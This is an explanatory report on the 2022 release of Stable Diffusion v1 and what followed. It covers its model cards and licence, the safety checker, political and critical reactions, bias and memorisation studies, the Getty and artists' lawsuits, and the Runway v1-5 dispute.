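# Reception of the Stable Diffusion v1 release and whether its model card commitments held

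## What did the v1 cards ask of users, and who released the model?

Stable Diffusion v1 is a family of text-to-image models, which produce pictures from written descriptions. Robin Rombach of LMU Munich and Patrick Esser of the company Runway led the work in 2022. Rombach belonged to CompVis, a university research group that had moved from Heidelberg to Munich. Another company, Stability AI, supplied the computing power. The model had open weights, meaning anyone could download its parameters and run or alter the model on their own computer. A common alteration is the fine-tune, a new version made by training the model further on images of one's choice.

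CompVis published the weights as numbered checkpoints (saved states from different points in training), each with a model card. A model card is a document in which developers describe a model's purpose, training, failures and excluded uses. Developers have little practical control over weights once others have copied them, so attempts to steer how people used Stable Diffusion depended largely on the card, the licence and people's willingness to follow them.

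### Two releases in August 2022

Researchers got the model before the public did. On 10 August 2022, Stability AI published its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, which credited Esser and Rombach with leading the work, linked to the code and card on CompVis's pages and promised a public release "soon". The company said more than 10,000 beta testers were by then making 1.7 million images a day. A week later, ETCentric reported in *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) that just over a thousand researchers had access to the code.

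The early-access terms were strict. Rombach published the first card in *stable diffusion*, a commit to CompVis's code repository, and listed the licence as "Proprietary". Recipients could use the weights only for research and could not pass them on without the authors' consent. They also could not distribute the kinds of content described in the card's section on misuse, so the list of misuses was binding on researchers with early access.

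That changed with the public release, on or around 22 August. Esser's *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* replaced the research terms with a new and far more permissive licence, and added a fourth checkpoint, v1-4, to the three that researchers already had. Stability AI announced the public release on 22 August, the date on the licence. Anyone could now download v1-1 to v1-4 from CompVis's pages on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, after ticking a box to say they had read and accepted the licence. On 23 August a member of Hugging Face's staff, meg (2022), proposed firmer wording for the download form in *Updating gated access wording to be more serious about license*, and a colleague merged it the next day.

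### The card text

Rombach and Esser wrote almost the same card for every checkpoint. In CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, they describe the model as "intended for research purposes only" and list five possible research areas. Some are clearly research, such as the study of bias or safe deployment, but generating artworks and applications in educational or creative tools are research only in a loose sense.

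The misuse section opens with a note that it comes from the card for DALL-E Mini and "applies in the same way to Stable Diffusion v1". DALL-E Mini was an open-source attempt to reproduce OpenAI's image generator DALL-E. Its card, which survives in a copy of Hugging Face's *DALL·E Mini Model Card*, was the work of Boris Dayma, Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues. The first rule in both cards is a broad one: do not use the model to make or spread images that create "hostile or alienating environments for people". Eight specific misuses follow:

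- demeaning, dehumanising or otherwise harmful representations of people, cultures or religions
- deliberate promotion of discriminatory content or harmful stereotypes
- impersonation of individuals without their consent
- sexual content without the consent of the people who might see it
- misinformation and disinformation
- representations of egregious violence and gore
- sharing copyrighted or licensed material in violation of its terms of use
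- sharing altered versions of such material in violation of its terms of use

Rombach and Esser kept the wording of all eight items and added only that the list was not complete, but the items do not fit Stable Diffusion perfectly. DALL-E Mini's developers reported that faces and people "are not generated properly", which made impersonation a fairly remote danger, whereas the Stable Diffusion cards use the weaker "may not be". The item on sexual content concerns the consent of the viewer, not of the person in the picture, so a sexual image of a real person fits better under impersonation or demeaning content. No item mentions children. The DALL-E Mini card also recommended filtering out potentially problematic content, for example with automated detectors, but Rombach and Esser left this out.

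CompVis drew the model's training data from LAION-5B, an index of about 5.85 billion web image links and captions. Rombach and Esser warned in the card that this dataset includes adult material and "is not fit for product use" unless developers add further safeguards. CompVis was clearer on its GitHub page that the warning covers the model as well as the dataset, advising against using "the provided weights" in services or products without such safeguards.

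The developers also acknowledged that they had not removed duplicate images from the training data and had observed "some degree of memorization" of those images, meaning that the model could reproduce them. The research-stage card did not include this warning, which Esser added for the public release. The authors also wrote that training mainly on English captions had made white and western cultures the default. In the GitHub copy of the card, Esser added a sentence advising viewer discretion whatever the user typed or intended, which the Hugging Face cards lack.

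### The safety checker, and how the cards differ

The cards for v1-1 and v1-3 don't mention the safety checker, a separate program that examines finished images and blanks those it classes as sexual. DeepInfra's copy of the v1-4 card, *Stable Diffusion v1-4 Model Card*, and Hugging Face's mirror of Runway's v1-5 card, *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, both cover it in an extra passage headed "Safety Module". The requests and warnings are otherwise the same in all the cards, and the v1-5 card still includes the phrase "research purposes only".

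Nathan Lambert proposed the passage for the v1-4 page, and it was added on 30 August, eight days after the public release, according to the edit history copied at Hugging Face (2022). The checker's files had already been on that page since 20 August, and Esser built the checker into CompVis's sample script for the public release. Users of v1-1 therefore had access to the same tool, but their card did not tell them that the developers expected them to use it.

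The checker uses CLIP, a model that places pictures and words on a common scale, to convert the finished image into a list of numbers. It then measures how close the result is to each of a set of sexual concepts. Each concept has its own threshold, set by hand, and an image that crosses any of them counts as unsafe. The developers kept the list of concepts hidden to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. CompVis's script replaced any flagged image with a stock picture and added an invisible watermark to every output to help people recognise it as machine-made.

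Even when it works properly, the checker addresses only one of the eight misuses and does nothing about impersonation, gore or disinformation. It was also optional in practice. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described it as included by default, with parameters that "can be readily adjusted". *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) used other classifiers to measure inappropriate images because the built-in checker had a high false positive rate.

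### What the licence bound people to do

The lead developers had at first wanted a looser licence. In a chat of 26 July 2022, Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, wrote that Esser and Rombach "would like to release as Apache", a standard software licence with no list of forbidden uses. The message appears in the English High Court's judgment in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, which the UK Judiciary published in November 2025. They instead issued CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), hereafter the OpenRAIL-M licence. Responsible AI Licenses, the initiative behind this type of licence, defines it as one that combines free access, including for commercial purposes, with limits on use that also apply to every derivative of the model.

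Users receive a perpetual, worldwide, royalty-free and irrevocable copyright licence, subject to conditions. An attachment lists eleven forbidden uses. Users may not break the law, exploit or harm minors, spread verifiable falsehoods to harm others, spread personal information that could harm someone, or defame or harass people. Two items forbid discrimination, and another forbids exploiting the vulnerabilities of particular groups. The other three forbid fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights, medical advice, and uses in law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes.

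Those final items look odd for an image generator, but Rombach and Esser based their licence on the one for BLOOM, a language model. The licence only partly overlaps with their model card. It has no separate item for gore or unwanted sexual content, both of which the card treats as misuses. It covers disinformation only when the purpose is to cause harm, copyright infringement only through the general ban on unlawful use, and impersonation only if it is also illegal, defamatory, harassing or otherwise within one of the eleven items. Unlike the card, the licence expressly protects minors.

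Anyone who distributes the model or a fine-tune must also write the use limits into their own terms as an enforceable provision, tell recipients about those limits and give them a copy of the licence. Offering the model as an online service counts as distribution, so these duties apply to companies whose customers never download the model.

The licensor also reserves the right to restrict use that violates the licence, "remotely or otherwise", and users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. The right to restrict use could have some effect on a hosted service, but it is hard to see how the licensor would exercise it over a file on a private computer. The licence also has no clause that expressly ends a user's copyright permission if they breach it.

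### "Research purposes only" and the first products

The card thus reserved the model for research, while the licence let people sell services built on it. The order of the changes suggests that the research-only sentence was simply left over. It dates from the first card, when it matched the terms, and it stayed when Esser rewrote the licence and parts of the card for the public release. The fairest statement of the developers' position in late August is probably on CompVis's GitHub page, which says that the licence permits commercial use, that the group does not recommend such use without extra safeguards, and that the weights "are research artifacts and should be treated as such".

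Stability AI's announcement of 22 August pointed readers to DreamStudio, its own web service, which was already running v1-4. That day the programmer Willison (2022) noted in *Stable Diffusion Public Release* that the service was free for the moment and that he could not tell how billing would work. On 17 October Stability AI (2022) announced $101 million in funding and reported well over a million registered DreamStudio users, who had made more than 170 million images. Mostaque gave BNN Bloomberg a figure of more than 1.5 million users that month. These are the company's own figures, but even the lowest would make DreamStudio a mass-market product within eight weeks of the announcement.

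Whether DreamStudio went against the card depends on the statement in question. It was not research, so it fell outside the card's intended use. But it had filters, the sort of addition the fitness warning called for, and the licence allowed it provided that Stability AI passed the licence's limits on to its users. The cards and the licence contain three kinds of statement, which need to be tested separately.

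| Kind of statement | Main examples | What would count as keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Request to users | Use the model for research; avoid the eight misuses; run it with the safety checker | People who use the model mostly do as the developers asked |
| Statement of fitness | Not fit for products without added safeguards; adult training images, memorisation, bias | The description proves accurate, and companies add safeguards before they build on the model |
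| Licence duty | Avoid the eleven forbidden uses; pass the limits on | Users stay within the limits, and every distributor attaches them with a copy of the licence |

Someone who makes gory images for private amusement ignores a request but may well breach no licence duty, while someone who shares a harmless fine-tune without the licence breaches a duty but ignores no request. A warning about the model's fitness for use can be accurate even if every company disregards it. The licensor has the right to restrict use but did not promise to do so, so leaving that right unused breaks no commitment, though it bears on whether the limits had any force.

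### The High Court on who released v1-1 to v1-4

To succeed on parts of its copyright and trade mark claims, the picture agency Getty Images had to show that Stability AI itself had published v1-1 to v1-4 on CompVis's pages. Stability AI accepted that it had supplied the computing resources and announced the release, but denied putting the weights online. Almost no witness could help, so Mrs Justice Joanna Smith decided the point from documents from the time.

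Getty's best evidence was Mostaque's own words. In June 2022 he mentioned "our cutting edge open image model" when writing to a potential backer, and told Amazon that the CompVis team was "part of team stability now". In July he wrote that "we" would release the model on both CompVis's and Stability AI's GitHub pages. The judge read these statements as those of a collaborator. The Stability AI page he had planned was not ready for the August launch, both August announcements linked to CompVis's pages, and the licence named Rombach, Esser "and contributors" as copyright owners. But when Stability AI released version 2.0 that November, it sent people to "our GitHub". The judge found no basis for holding that the company had published the v1 weights on CompVis's pages or been the "moving force" behind their publication, and concluded that it was not directly liable for wrongs arising from that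 release.

The finding concerned only direct liability, because Getty had expressly given up any argument that Stability AI was jointly liable with CompVis. Under English law, funding, assisting or even commissioning the release would not have been enough to make the company directly liable. The judge accepted that Stability AI had funded the model, taken part in its development and publicised its launch. No one disputed that the company offered v1 through its own programming interface and v1-4 through DreamStudio. Outside court, the company claimed a larger role. In its October 2022 funding announcement, it called itself "the company behind Stable Diffusion", and Stability AI (2023) told Congress that it had "collaborated with research partners to release" the model.

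On 8 August 2022, before the launch, Apolinário Passos, apparently an engineer at Hugging Face, asked in a chat with Stability AI staff whether the academic model and the company's service should share a name. He raised the possibility that someone would use the open model without safeguards to make "horrible things" and post them as Stable Diffusion. If the release were purely academic, he wrote, the developers could point to the model card, which admitted bias and advised against production use, as they had with an earlier model. But if a commercial service had the same name, the two "may be hard to disentangle". He suggested a different name for the research model, but two days later Stability AI announced it as Stable Diffusion.

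## How did politicians, commentators, researchers and artists judge the release?

Passos had worried that people would blame a company's brand for what others did with an unfiltered research model. That happened about a month later. In September 2022, Anna Eshoo, a Democratic US representative from California, wrote to National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan and Alondra Nelson, head of the White House science office. She expressed "grave concerns" about Stability AI's "unsafe release" of Stable Diffusion.

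### Eshoo's letter

Eshoo compared the model with OpenAI's DALL-E 2, a hosted service that blocked many kinds of image. She wrote that Stability AI had let anyone use its model without "any hard restrictions". She cited pictures of beaten Asian women posted in chat rooms and pornography of real people posted on the forum 4chan. She also thought it "plausible and probable" that people had made sexual images of real children. She gave no evidence for that, and accepted that nobody could know how much illegal use took place on private computers.

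A message from Mostaque on Stable Diffusion's Discord server was the most awkward item for the company. He told anyone who wanted to produce sexual or offensive images to "make it on your own GPUs when the model is released", meaning their own graphics processors. According to Eshoo, he then told them which ones would work, and she treated this as instruction in misuse. The message could also be read as an order to keep such material off the company's service. Either way, Mostaque expected people to make offensive images with the model and raised no objection to their doing so on their own hardware.

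Eshoo also claimed, wrongly, that Stability AI "took no discernable steps" against misuse before the release. Her own letter mentions the licence terms and the tool for blocking undesirable images, and the developers had given the model to researchers first. Her stronger point was that users could easily get round the tool, and she could fairly have said that the company took no steps that would stop a determined user.

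Eshoo compared the dual uses of AI models to those of nuclear materials, which can produce energy or "horrible atrocities". The United States already restricted exports of some dual-use technical data, so she asked the two officials to investigate using the same powers against unsafe models and to brief her on any further authority they needed. She still supported wide access to AI, but preferred to provide it through a national research cloud where people could use and test systems.

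Export controls would have been awkward to apply because Rombach's group worked in Munich and Stability AI was an English company. Copies were also spreading quickly. Smith (2025), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, cites a press report of 17 October 2022 in which the company put downloads at more than 200,000.

### The reply, and what the government did

Ryan Khurana, chief of staff at the generative AI company WOMBO.ai, answered Eshoo in October 2022 in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI*. He argued that every general-purpose tool has unintended uses, and that the law should punish offenders rather than restrict the tool in advance. He said that few people want gatekeepers for the whole internet just because some sites are malicious, and that nobody judges Photoshop by its worst users. He added that the First Amendment protects much repugnant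 speech, that Stability AI offered a filtered version through its API, and that cheap open models were weakening the dominance of companies with the most computing power.

Khurana's company was in the business he was defending, though his argument doesn't depend on that. The argument is weakest on enforcement, because punishing people after they misuse the model requires finding them, and Khurana acknowledged that the open code let people remove the filters and run the model on their own hardware. He thought better detection tools, some built on the same technology, could help. But those tools work on images that people share, and can do little about images kept on a private computer.

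The US government did not impose export controls on Stable Diffusion. In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of open weights, and the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, reported in July 2024. It found too little evidence to justify restricting them and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. The order concerned models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and Stable Diffusion v1 has roughly one billion, so the report was not a judgment of the 2022 release. Commerce wrote export controls for model weights in January 2025 but exempted open weights, and in May it said it would rescind the rule.

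Eshoo later took a position more protective of open models than her letter might suggest. In August 2024 she and seven other California members of Congress asked the state's governor to veto SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, partly because of its likely effects on open-source development. The two positions are compatible, since she had always said she wanted wide access, but by then she was warning about the harms of restricting it.

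### Commentators for and against

Much of the early commentary was enthusiastic. A week after the release, Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that the crucial difference from DALL-E was that the developers had "released the whole thing". He was most impressed by what other people had already built, including a Photoshop plugin and a feature that turned a crude drawing into a finished picture. He had never managed to get the composition he wanted from DALL-E with words alone.

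The writer of the AI newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge went further in *Stable Diffusion Is the Most Important AI Art Model Ever*, written within 72 hours of the release. The writer argued that openness should come before privacy and control but not before safety, and that Stability AI had achieved both openness and safety. As evidence of safety, the writer cited the OpenRAIL-M licence, which they considered a reasonable guardrail because it applied the same limits to every derivative model, though they admitted that harm might still happen.

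Three MIT researchers, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, took almost the opposite view in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*. They listed ten precautions that OpenAI had taken with DALL-E 2, from curating the training data to banning users who entered too many suspicious prompts, and knew of no clear case of anyone getting particularly offensive images from it. Stability AI had released a comparable model less than five months after DALL-E 2, with a safety classifier that worked poorly and that users could disable. They wrote that even the plan to approve people before giving them the weights had failed, because someone leaked the weights a few days early.

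They also blamed OpenAI, which had made imitation easier to fund by showing that such a model was possible and publishing many of the details. OpenAI's long report on risks barely covered imitators. In their view, a responsible developer should limit what a model can do and who can access it, and make an honest case that its benefits outweigh its harms. They thought neither model met the last condition, since the main benefit they could see was entertainment and the harms included sexual images of real people made without consent.

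The best answer to Khurana's comparison with Photoshop is that the new models made fakes much easier to produce. Fakes made with older tools took skill, time or many pictures of the victim, whereas Casper and colleagues pointed out that the new models needed very little of any of these. Even if people can already commit an abuse, it is fair to ask how much easier a tool would make it before releasing the tool.

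The "copycat" part of the argument is weaker. Rombach, Esser and their co-authors published the paper behind Stable Diffusion's design on 20 December 2021, and CompVis released code and weights for an earlier model the next day. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 paper came out in April 2022. Stability AI credited DALL-E 2 as one of several influences, but Stable Diffusion's design came mainly from CompVis's own work, so greater secrecy at OpenAI might have delayed a similar model without preventing it.

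Abhishek Gupta, founder of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, based his column *Unstable Diffusion* (Gupta, 2022) on Reddit discussions of a Discord server where people made sexual images with the open model. He focused on the people depicted, who he wrote would have to keep debunking new fakes, some of them plausible because they matched places the person had really visited. Moderators would also struggle, because many sites block known abusive images by comparing digital fingerprints, and that fails when a model can produce endless variations. Without calling for closed models, Gupta wanted developers to plan for how people would combine a model with forums and other software, and to recognise that controls on a hosted service lose much of their value when an open version is also available.

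### The artists' case

Some admirers of the model were uneasy about its training images. Willison noted that the people who made the images had not consented to their use and that the model could threaten their livelihoods. He compared refusing to use such a model to being vegan, and said he respected people who refused but would not join them. He said he might switch to a model trained only on out-of-copyright images if it were good enough.

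Living artists had a more direct grievance, because users were putting their names into prompts. NightCafe, a paid image service that had adopted Stable Diffusion, offered its customers suggested artists, including Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of fantasy scenes, and Simon Stålenhag, a Swedish artist who had spoken out against the practice. In September 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that Rutkowski's name appeared in about 93,000 prompts on Lexica, a search engine for Stable Diffusion images, compared with about 2,000 or fewer for Picasso's. Gupta added that people used artists' names to improve sexual images, attaching the artists to work they would never have agreed to make.

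The card and the licence gave these artists little protection. The card discouraged sharing copyrighted material in breach of that material's terms, and the licence banned unlawful uses. But copyright generally protects particular works rather than a style, so a user could imitate Rutkowski's style without violating either document.

Unlike OpenAI, the developers had named their training data, so Willison and the writer Andy Baio could build a search tool for more than 12 million of the images, about 2% of the roughly 600 million used for the last three August checkpoints. Nearly half came from 100 websites, including over a million from Pinterest. Of the artists they searched for, the late American painter Thomas Kinkade had the most images, with 9,268, and only three of the top 25 were still alive. The sample was small and reveals little about how well the model could imitate anyone, but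 artists could use the tool to check whether the sample included their work.

One rightsholder argued in *Legal issue(s)*, a complaint posted on CompVis's Hugging Face page, apparently in early 2023, that CompVis had no right to issue the model under the OpenRAIL-M licence. EU copyright law has one data-mining exception for research organisations and another for everyone else, and rightsholders can opt out of the second. The rightsholder said that because CompVis was a university group that had not processed opt-outs, it could rely only on the research exception and so should limit the model to non-profit research and cultural work. That limit would have brought the licence much closer to the card's "research purposes only" sentence, which the rightsholder did not mention.

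Another user replied that the model stored features of pictures rather than the pictures themselves, and that the general exception was probably the right one because Stability AI was not a scientific organisation. The complainant answered that the page belonged to CompVis. They set a deadline of 24 April for a formal response. About a week after the deadline, they reported that neither CompVis nor Hugging Face had made a reasonable effort to resolve the matter.

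### Testing the admissions about bias and memorisation

Researchers soon tested Rombach and Esser's admission in the card that the model tended to treat white and western people as the default. In the 2023 study Stable Bias, Sasha Luccioni and colleagues asked v1-4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL-E 2 for portraits of people in 146 occupations, then compared the results with images whose prompts named a gender and ethnicity. All three models under-represented marginalised groups, and DALL-E 2 was the least diverse despite OpenAI's tighter controls.

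Federico Bianchi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Stable Diffusion in the same year and found that stereotypes often survived when users wrote prompts designed to counter them. This makes the problem more serious than a bad default, which a careful user could correct. The card's warning was accurate, but a user who read it could do little with it.

The other admission was that the model had partly memorised images that appeared more than once in the training data. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested this in a 2023 paper on extracting training data. They picked the 350,000 most duplicated images and generated 500 pictures from each one's caption, or 175 million in all. They looked for captions that repeatedly produced nearly the same picture and compared those pictures with the originals. They found 94 copied images using a strict automatic measure, and 109 in total after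 checking by eye.

That is about three in every 10,000 of the images most likely to be copied, so ordinary users would seldom get a copy by accident. But the experiment showed that the model could reproduce training images, and it supported the developers' explanation, since most of the copied images had at least 100 duplicates.

At the Getty trial in 2025, the two sides' technical experts agreed that Stable Diffusion generated what looked like Getty's watermark, often distorted, because it had been trained on images carrying that mark. How often this happened depended heavily on the prompt, and the experts could not give a precise rate. Watermarks are a harder problem than duplicate photographs because developers can delete repeated copies of one picture, but the same logo may appear on millions of different ones. Stability AI admitted that one English-language part of LAION-5B alone listed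 about 12.3 million items from Getty's websites, though Smith declined to find how many the developers had used in training.

### The courts

Getty began its English case against Stability AI in January 2023 with broad claims about copying. Before the end of the trial, it dropped the largest, over training, because it accepted that it had no evidence of training in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim over copied outputs, because Stability AI had blocked the prompts in question. The court therefore never decided whether training Stable Diffusion on Getty's pictures was lawful.

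The remaining copyright claim concerned the model itself. UK law forbids importing or distributing an "infringing copy", which can include an article made abroad if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the model's weights met that definition, though it did not claim that they contained its pictures. In her ruling of 4 November 2025, Smith accepted that an "article" could be intangible, such as a file, but held that a model that had never stored or reproduced a work could not be an infringing copy of it.

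TechnoLlama, a legal blog that welcomed the decision, quotes an expert who compared the 220 terabytes of LAION-5B with the 3.44 gigabytes of the v1 weights. The weights are too small to store the whole dataset, but they could store a few images, as Carlini's experiment had shown. The judge knew that models could memorise images, but she had no evidence that this one had memorised any of Getty's copyright works.

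Getty did win part of its trade mark claim, over watermarks that the models had memorised. Smith found that v1 had infringed the marks of iStock, a Getty business, by generating its watermark, and that version 2 had infringed Getty's own. She called these findings "historic and extremely limited in scope". For v1 they rested on two example images, and they covered only Stability AI's filtered hosted services, since the company was not directly liable for the unfiltered copies on CompVis's pages.

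Both sides asked to appeal. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission on the meaning of "infringing copy" but refused Stability AI permission on trade marks. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that she also ordered an inquiry into trade mark damages, but made Getty pay 69.4% of Stability AI's costs, with about £4.4 million due on account. The costs order is a fair indication that Stability AI won more of the case.

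The appeal could still change how UK law treats every model trained abroad. Tobitt (2025) reported in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’* that the judge saw "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software. She described the issue as one of pure law, but Fairhurst (2026) doubted this in *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*, because her ruling also relied on complicated facts and on Getty's concessions about what the weights contained. A claimant with proof that a model had memorised its work might do better than Getty. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the Court of Appeal hearing in 2026.

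In the United States, artists including the cartoonist Sarah Andersen brought a class action in January 2023 that now covers Stability AI, Runway, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt. In August 2024, Judge William Orrick refused to dismiss their copyright claims, including the claim that Stability AI induced others to infringe by distributing the model. The ruling let the artists gather evidence but did not decide whether their claims were valid. Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* describes a later suit by Evox Productions, an automotive photography company, over at least 100,000 of its pictures.

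The artists' case has moved slowly. On 28 September 2026 Judge Orrick granted their request for more time, over Stability AI's opposition, and set a hearing for 29 September 2027, more than five years after the release. At that hearing he will consider whether the case can proceed as a class action and whether he can decide any of it without a trial. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), he has set no trial date but wrote that he did not expect to allow further delays.

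## Why did Runway release v1-5, and why did Stability AI object?

Stability AI was expected to follow the August checkpoints with v1-5, and by October 2022 users were complaining that the company had been promising it for weeks. The new checkpoint was a modest step from v1-4. According to a copy of its card on Hugging Face, the developers started both versions from v1-2 and used the same selection of images, but trained v1-5 for 595,000 steps instead of 225,000.

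### The delay, the upload and the takedown request

Daniel Jeffries, an executive at Stability AI, explained the delay that month in a post called *Why the Future of Open Source AI is So Much Bigger Than Stable Diffusion 1.5*. He cited criticism of the explicit images people were making and of the training data. He also argued that open-source AI might not survive if its developers ignored reasonable complaints. Some readers took the post as a response to Eshoo's letter from the month before.

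Runway went ahead and published v1-5 on its own Hugging Face page on 20 October, according to *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a study of successive Stable Diffusion versions. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take the model down. A Hugging Face staff member announced the request in a public thread on Runway's page titled *Legal issue(s)* (a later copyright complaint on CompVis's page has the same title). He wrote that Stability AI had called the upload "a leak of their IP". Hugging Face had not yet received a formal legal request and did not know what the two companies had agreed. It marked the page as disputed and asked both companies to respond publicly.

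Cristóbal Valenzuela, Runway's chief executive, wrote that v1-5 continued the research of Esser and Rombach, that the model was under the OpenRAIL-M licence and that there had been "no breach of IP". He then thanked Stability AI for its "compute donation", which was pointed wording, since a donor doesn't normally own what the recipient makes with the gift. Stability AI's lawyers withdrew the request, apparently within a day, and Hugging Face closed the thread. Stability AI gave no reason there for changing its mind. Turing Post's *Runway Chronicles* describes the two companies as having gone from friends to foes.

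Valenzuela wrote that the release served Runway's mission to "empower anyone to create the impossible", but he said little about its timing and did not address the case for waiting. Some users guessed that Runway was keeping a promise Stability AI had broken, while others guessed that it wanted publicity from the Stable Diffusion name. Runway had also published an inpainting model, which redraws a chosen part of a picture, trained from v1-5. One user pointed out that Hugging Face had already added that model to its own software library and called it official, so Runway had some reason to consider itself a legitimate publisher.

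### Why the licence favoured Runway

The OpenRAIL-M licence allows people to distribute derivatives of the original model, including any model "created or initialized by transfer of patterns of the weights" of the original to achieve similar performance. v1-5 clearly qualifies because it started from the weights of v1-2. Runway therefore had permission to publish it on the licence's usual terms. Runway also employed Esser, one of the copyright owners.

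The licence allows people to share derivatives but doesn't oblige them to publish unfinished work, and developers can add their own terms to their own modifications. One user in the thread therefore went too far in arguing that nobody could steal or leak a model based on Stable Diffusion because the licence had made all such models a gift to everyone. If an outsider had copied v1-5 from Stability AI's servers, the company might well have had a good claim. But Runway was a co-developer, so Stability AI needed something beyond the licence, such as sole ownership of the extra training or a private agreement that Runway would wait. A user suspected such an agreement existed, but neither company produced one in the thread. Stability AI's quick withdrawal suggests that its claim was weak, though the company may also have wanted to end the bad publicity.

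The licence gave no developer much power to hold a version back for safety. It didn't specify what tests a new version must pass or who had to approve it. When several organisations hold the same weights and have no agreement about release, any of them can end a delay by publishing.

Stability AI did have power over later versions, because it paid for the training. According to the v1-5 card, training took 150,000 hours of processor time on high-end chips, which few volunteers could have afforded. Brooks (2023), testifying to the US Senate for Stability AI, said the company "took over the exclusive development" of Stable Diffusion in 2022. A company that trains a model alone can decide when to release it and what to leave out of the training data.

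### What users said about the delay

Most people in the thread sided with Runway. They mainly argued that delay was pointless after v1-4, because people had quickly learned to turn off the safety checker and make whatever they liked. One user predicted that if Stability AI restricted later versions, fewer people would upgrade and the community would split between old and new models. Like Khurana, he preferred detecting and punishing misuse to restricting the model. Others objected to any filtering of the training images. They said a model, like an art student, needs to learn anatomy to draw clothed people properly, and they preferred to filter the model's output instead.

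The users who defended Stability AI were mostly worried about politics. One wrote that Congress was already considering whether Stable Diffusion was a security risk, and that Runway's release might have destroyed any chance of open-source AI. The same user said that Runway should have chosen a different name and that tests had shown v1-5 to be unstable, but gave no link to the tests when asked. When others compared Stable Diffusion to Photoshop, someone replied that Photoshop blocks the editing of banknote pictures, which shows that general-purpose tools can have built-in limits. But Photoshop is closed software, and another user thought that most open-source image editors had no such block.

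The first argument is strong for v1-5 itself. That model came from the same starting point and the same images as v1-4, so withholding it would have denied people a somewhat better model without preventing any obvious kind of misuse. The argument is weaker against delay in general, because people tend to build on whichever version becomes standard. If a filtered model had come out before v1-5, more of the later fine-tunes might have started from it.

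### Version 2.0 and the protest

Stability AI released version 2.0 in November 2022, about a month after the dispute, and this time filtered sexual images out of the training data. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes Mostaque's explanation on Discord that an open model could not contain both children and sexual content, so the company had to "get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW" ("not safe for work", mostly sexual material). He was concerned that people would use a model trained on both to create child abuse images. He added that no critic had given him a good reason to publish such a model.

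Mostaque also told critics that they could restore sexual content through fine-tuning, and compared the model to a pizza base that people could add their own toppings to. His answer was honest, but it shows that while filtering the training data makes misuse harder for someone who simply downloads the model, it does much less to stop someone willing to train it further.

Many users were furious. Meyer (2022) reported in Fortune that the pictures were noticeably better but the company's choices were controversial. On Reddit's Stable Diffusion forum, "a step back" and "a regression" were among the milder comments, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted*. Unstable Diffusion, the community Gupta had written about, planned to raise money for models without restrictions. One of its moderators argued that nobody restricts what an artist's brush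 can draw.

Much of the anger was about artists' names, because adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" to a prompt no longer had the desired effect. The Algorithmic Bridge said that Stability AI had removed the names of famous modern artists from the image labels. Mostaque denied removing artists on purpose and said the cause was a new text encoder, the part of the model that turns a prompt into numbers. Version 1 used OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data was secret but evidently included many artists and celebrities. Version 2 used a replacement trained on LAION's public data, which had far fewer. Mostaque's account is more specific and would explain the change without deliberate removal.

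The writer of The Algorithmic Bridge, who had praised the August release as both open and safe, again sided with the company. They suspected that it was trying to avoid lawsuits, but thought that artists were better protected whatever the motive. A reader pointed out that Midjourney, a closed service, could train on nudes and then block prompts, whereas the developer of an open model cannot see anyone's prompts and has to filter the training data instead, which reduces quality more. Users made the same complaint about Stable Diffusion 3 in 2024, when 404 Media reported that some blamed the removal of adult images for the badly deformed bodies the model generated.

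### Were the later versions safer?

Wu and colleagues compared v1-5 with version 2.1, released in December 2022, and SDXL, released in July 2023. They collected 1,334 prompts likely to produce unsafe images, many of them written by real users, and generated ten images per prompt with each model, for a total of 40,020. They then calculated the share of images that the v1 safety checker flagged.

The average fell from 20.9% for v1-5 to 14.4% for version 2.1 and 11.3% for SDXL, relative drops of almost a third and nearly half. The researchers chose prompts that were likely to cause trouble, so these are not rates for ordinary use. The checker looks for sexual content, so the figures measure little else.

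To check for other kinds of harm, two of the researchers examined pictures made from a smaller set of 30 prompts. They judged that violent, disturbing, hateful and political images were about as unsafe in all three versions. The filter probably worked better on sexual images because LAION had labelled them in its dataset. Version 2.1 still produced nudes in response to some artists' names, including when the user had asked for clothes. SDXL did much better on these prompts, but Stability AI did not disclose how it had filtered that model's training data, so the researchers could only guess at the cause.

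Wu and colleagues also found that gender stereotypes had grown worse. When they requested portraits of people in ten occupations, v1-5 showed only one gender for two of the occupations, while SDXL did so for eight. Better images were also harder to identify as fakes. A detector trained on v1-5 images detected 98.4% of that model's fakes but only 36.7% of SDXL's. A second detector, which used text as well as the image, fell from 96.0% to 81.7%, and retraining raised it to at least 96.6% on all three versions. The users who preferred detection to restriction therefore had a workable idea, but the detectors need continual updating.

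### Runway's removal of v1-5, and the copies

Version 1-5 remained popular long after its successors appeared. In August 2024 Jeff Allen, a data scientist at the Integrity Institute, found that it had more than six million downloads from Hugging Face in a month, the most of any image generator on the site. His figure appears in IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), whose authors had been asking companies why the model was still available after researchers linked it and its training data to child abuse images.

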